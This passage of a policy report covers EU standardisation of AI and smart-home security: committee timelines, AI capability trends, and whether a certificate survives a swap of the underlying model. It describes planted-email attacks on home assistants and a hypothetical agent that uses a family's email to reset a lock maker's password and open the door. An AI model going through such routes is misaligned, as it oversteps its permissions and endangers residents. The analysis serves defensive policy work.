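| First AI Act standard, on quality management | Commission's request (May 2023) to publication (July 2026) | 38 |
| First Cyber Resilience Act standard, on general security | Commission's request (February 2025) to publication (November 2026) | 21 |
| Matter | Average gap between versions, November 2022 to June 2026 | 4.8 |

Matter's figure is low because each version revises an existing text. Amazon, Apple, Google and the Alliance announced the project in December 2019 and took nearly three years to finish the first version, so an industry alliance isn't necessarily quick when it starts from nothing.

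The AI Act standards have been the slowest. The European Commission's original deadline was April 2025. That month, CEN and CENELEC told Euronews that the work would probably finish in 2026 (Kroet, 2025). *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) nevertheless set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, 69 days away, and the two bodies missed that as well.

According to ETUC, the Commission mostly blames a shortage of technical expertise. In its presentation to EU governments (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025), the committee mentions the complexity of the subject, the time needed for consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard before. Smith's *What happened* adds that existing international work didn't cover some of the Act's requirements. Money could help with the shortage of experts, but it wouldn't remove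 the difficulty of writing the first standard on a subject.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC approved small drafting groups and an optional final vote, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

The quality management standard was the first test of the shortcut. Its working group had agreed on the text unanimously, but the draft failed its public enquiry in January 2026. ETUC reports that it fell short on both the number of countries in favour and their share of the population, and that it attracted 1,288 comments. The experts revised it, and the national bodies held the final vote after all. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates the approval to June. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication in July, and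 the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

That standard covers only one of the ten subjects in the Commission's request. According to the European Parliament, the other standards were still in development in October, including the one on human oversight, which is the closest to a confirmation rule. In December 2025 the committee expected to send a combined draft on logging, transparency and oversight to public enquiry on 23 January. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, shows that by July the committee had split the draft into three, all still unfinished. The October measures may have saved some months, but a full set by the end of 2026 no longer looks achievable.

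Work on standards for the Cyber Resilience Act has gone better. CEN's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025), a draft on general security principles, entered public enquiry in October 2025 with a listed publication date of February 2027. It is probably the general standard that appeared in November 2026, three months early. The drafters could build on decades of security practice, which the AI committee couldn't do for much of its work. These two cases suggest, though only weakly, that an unfamiliar subject slows a committee at least as much as its voting rules do.

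### Ten doublings

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about tenfold in a year.

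During an 18-month standards project, the length of tasks that AI assistants can handle would double five times, growing 32-fold. During a 36-month project, it would double ten times, growing about 1,000-fold. If assistants could handle ten-minute errands when the 36-month project began, they could handle about a month of full-time work by the time the committee published its standard. Between one version of the Matter standard and the next, task length would grow about 2.5-fold.

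This illustrates the difference in pace, but it is a poor forecast for household devices. Writing software is a different task from detecting a cat in a microwave, and a speaker maker may choose a cheap, fast model over the most capable one. The measure also uses a 50% success rate, so it is little help in judging whether an assistant opens the wrong door once in 10,000 commands. The trend may not continue for three more years, either. METR published a note on the measure's limitations in January 2026, partly to correct misinterpretations.

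How quickly a standard goes out of date as AI models change depends on what it regulates. ETSI's 2020 ban on universal default passwords is as useful now as it was then, although home assistants have changed a great deal. A list of phrases that attackers plant in emails might be out of date before the committee finished voting on it. A list of actions that need a resident's approval falls somewhere in between, because drafters can include unlocking the front door now but can't foresee everything an assistant will be able to do in three years.

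### Certified in January, changed in March

Suppose a laboratory tests a kitchen speaker in January 2028, just after the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full. The speaker sends a family's requests to a rented AI model on the supplier's servers. In March the supplier replaces that model with a newer one. The speaker and the software on it stay the same, and the family may not know that anything has changed.

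| What the laboratory found in January | Does it still hold in March? |
|---|---|
| The muted microphone captures nothing | Yes |
| The lock waits for a resident's approval | Yes |
| The assistant loses access when a resident revokes it | Yes, if ordinary software enforces this |
| The assistant ignored a set of planted emails | Unknown |
| The assistant declined most hazardous tasks | Unknown |

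The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. The speaker still has the same purpose in March, so whether it needs a new assessment depends on whether the new model affects compliance. The maker can find that out only by testing the model, which is much of the work of a new assessment, and a maker that doesn't test can truthfully say it knows of no effect.

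The maker could also argue that the model isn't part of the product. The Act covers remote processing if the product needs it to perform a function and if the maker designed the software or was responsible for its development. A model that Google builds for its own speaker clearly qualifies, but one rented from another company may not.

Even if the March change is a substantial modification, a maker that follows a cited standard can again do its own assessment of the assistant. If the change isn't substantial, the law still requires the maker to deal with security flaws throughout the support period, normally at least five years, and to keep its risk assessment up to date. Under the EU's new product liability directive, the maker also can't escape liability by showing that a later update under its control caused the defect.

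The AI Act has a similar rule for talking toys that count as high-risk, except that a change isn't a substantial modification if the maker planned for it in the original assessment. A toy maker could arguably set out in advance which tests any replacement model must pass and then, without a new assessment, switch to any model that passes them.

Matter certification wouldn't detect the March change. The Alliance certifies a product with a particular version of its software, and the speaker's own software hasn't changed. Retesting would also reveal little, because the Matter tests check whether a device handles commands correctly, while the new model affects which commands the assistant sends. The Alliance's product security programme would be a better place for a rule on model changes, since it already covers remote processes.

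ETSI's baseline standard for AI systems, EN 304 223, deals most directly with changing models. It requires developers to treat a major update as a new version and test its security again, but the developers judge which updates are major.

### Keeping a certificate up to date

The cheapest remedy is to rely on requirements that hold for any model. The lock maker pays for the engineering once, and the March change requires no new test. But more capable models could weaken these requirements. The test program that obeys every email does only what the email tells it, while a capable agent told to get the door open might use the family's email account to reset the password for the lock maker's website, then unlock the door from there. The January result holds only for the routes the laboratory tried, so laboratories would need to look for new routes from time to time, perhaps using a strong model.

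Another remedy is to repeat the tests at each update. This is the only one of the four that measures a new model's behaviour before the model reaches every home, but it can take tens of thousands of trials. Sharing test results would reduce the number of trials each maker has to run. If ten speaker makers rent the same model, the supplier could run the common tests once, and each maker would test only its own instructions and tools.

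Retesting can also delay an improvement. Suppose attackers target 1,000 homes a week, and the old model opens the door in 5.5% of them and the new one in 2.0%. Gray Swan measured roughly this improvement between two recent Claude models. Requiring a six-week retest before the switch would let attackers into 35 more homes each week, or 210 in total. A standard could instead let the maker switch immediately and finish the tests within a month, provided the maker can return to the old model if the new one fails. That may not always be possible, because suppliers eventually retire old models.

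Drafters could also keep the main standard stable and put the parts that go out of date quickly, such as the set of test attacks, in an annex that a small group revises every few months. An alliance could do this fairly easily. It is harder in the EU, because the presumption of conformity applies to the text the Commission has cited. The Commission cited the quality management standard three months after it was published. Even if a committee changed an annex through CEN and CENELEC's urgent four-month procedure, a similar wait would bring the total to seven months, or nearly two of METR's doubling periods.

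JTC 21 has started to separate its material in this way. According to ETUC, it set aside contributions for a catalogue of AI risks to finish its risk management standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026. Portail Qualité includes a checklist of AI risks among the committee's drafts and classes it as a technical report. A committee can revise a report more easily than a standard, but a report can't impose requirements. A group that could change binding requirements every few months would need some public oversight, which would slow it down.

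The last remedy is a duty to monitor products after sale and report problems. CEN's draft has clauses on monitoring products and reviewing their risks, and says that parts of the risk assessment may need to be repeated when circumstances change. In one example, the draft treats it as foreseeable that tenants will connect a smart door lock to another company's home automation system, so a lock maker following the draft should consider assistants it has never tested. An annex contains a sample agreement between a manufacturer and its suppliers. A speaker maker could use such an agreement to demand notice before its supplier changes the AI model.

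The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. Monitoring can catch problems that no drafter or tester foresaw, but someone usually has to be attacked first, and the maker has to find out about it.

A gradual release would make monitoring safer. If a maker with a million customers gives the new model to 1% of them, and each household issues 20 commands a day, the maker will record 200,000 commands in a day, more than most laboratories could test in a fortnight. But the maker learns only about failures that its software records or residents report, and those 10,000 households are exposed to the new model's failures before everyone else.

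For harmful choices like the one in the microwave experiment, a standard would have to rely on repeated tests and monitoring. The maker would probably do both itself.

### Who can keep up with a faster committee

Speeding up the work can exclude people who don't write standards for a living. JTC 21 circulated its revised text on logging, transparency and human oversight in December 2025, accepted requests for reconsideration until 4 January, and discussed them on 7 and 9 January. Anyone who wanted to challenge the editor's answers therefore had to do much of the work over Christmas. For the text on accuracy and robustness, the committee began its discussion the day after the deadline for requests. According to ETUC, other experts met for three days in Delft in early January, and the London meeting on quality management was scheduled for five days in March. People could join both online, but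 a charity with one AI specialist would still lose that person for eight working days.

The plan to skip the final vote has a different drawback. CEN-CENELEC explained that when a draft passes its enquiry, the committee can publish it and leave the comments for the next edition. A consumer group might point out at the enquiry that a standard lacks a confirmation rule, persuade everyone, and still have to wait for the rule while companies sell products built to the first edition.

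Evidence also suggests that smaller organisations are still taking part. According to CEN-CENELEC, the consumer body ANEC contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning. A month after the boards adopted the measures, about 200 people registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen. ETUC lists consumer, trade union and small-business organisations and the children's rights group 5Rights among those represented. The failed enquiry in January is the strongest evidence that outsiders can still stop a text, since national bodies held back a draft that the working group had unanimously agreed on.

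Nobody seems to have compared participation before and after the measures, although the committee could do so quite easily. In spring 2025, before it sped up its work, 146 of its 195 eligible participants answered a survey about who they were and how much time they gave to the committee. Repeating the survey would show whether the smaller organisations had dropped out or cut their hours.

Hurrying also makes more sense for some texts than for others. A rule requiring locks to wait for approval will be just as useful in three years, so a committee can give a consumer group a few extra weeks to read it, even though homes go without the rule in the meantime. A set of test attacks loses its value within months, so it needs a fast procedure, and a mistake in it lasts only until the next revision.
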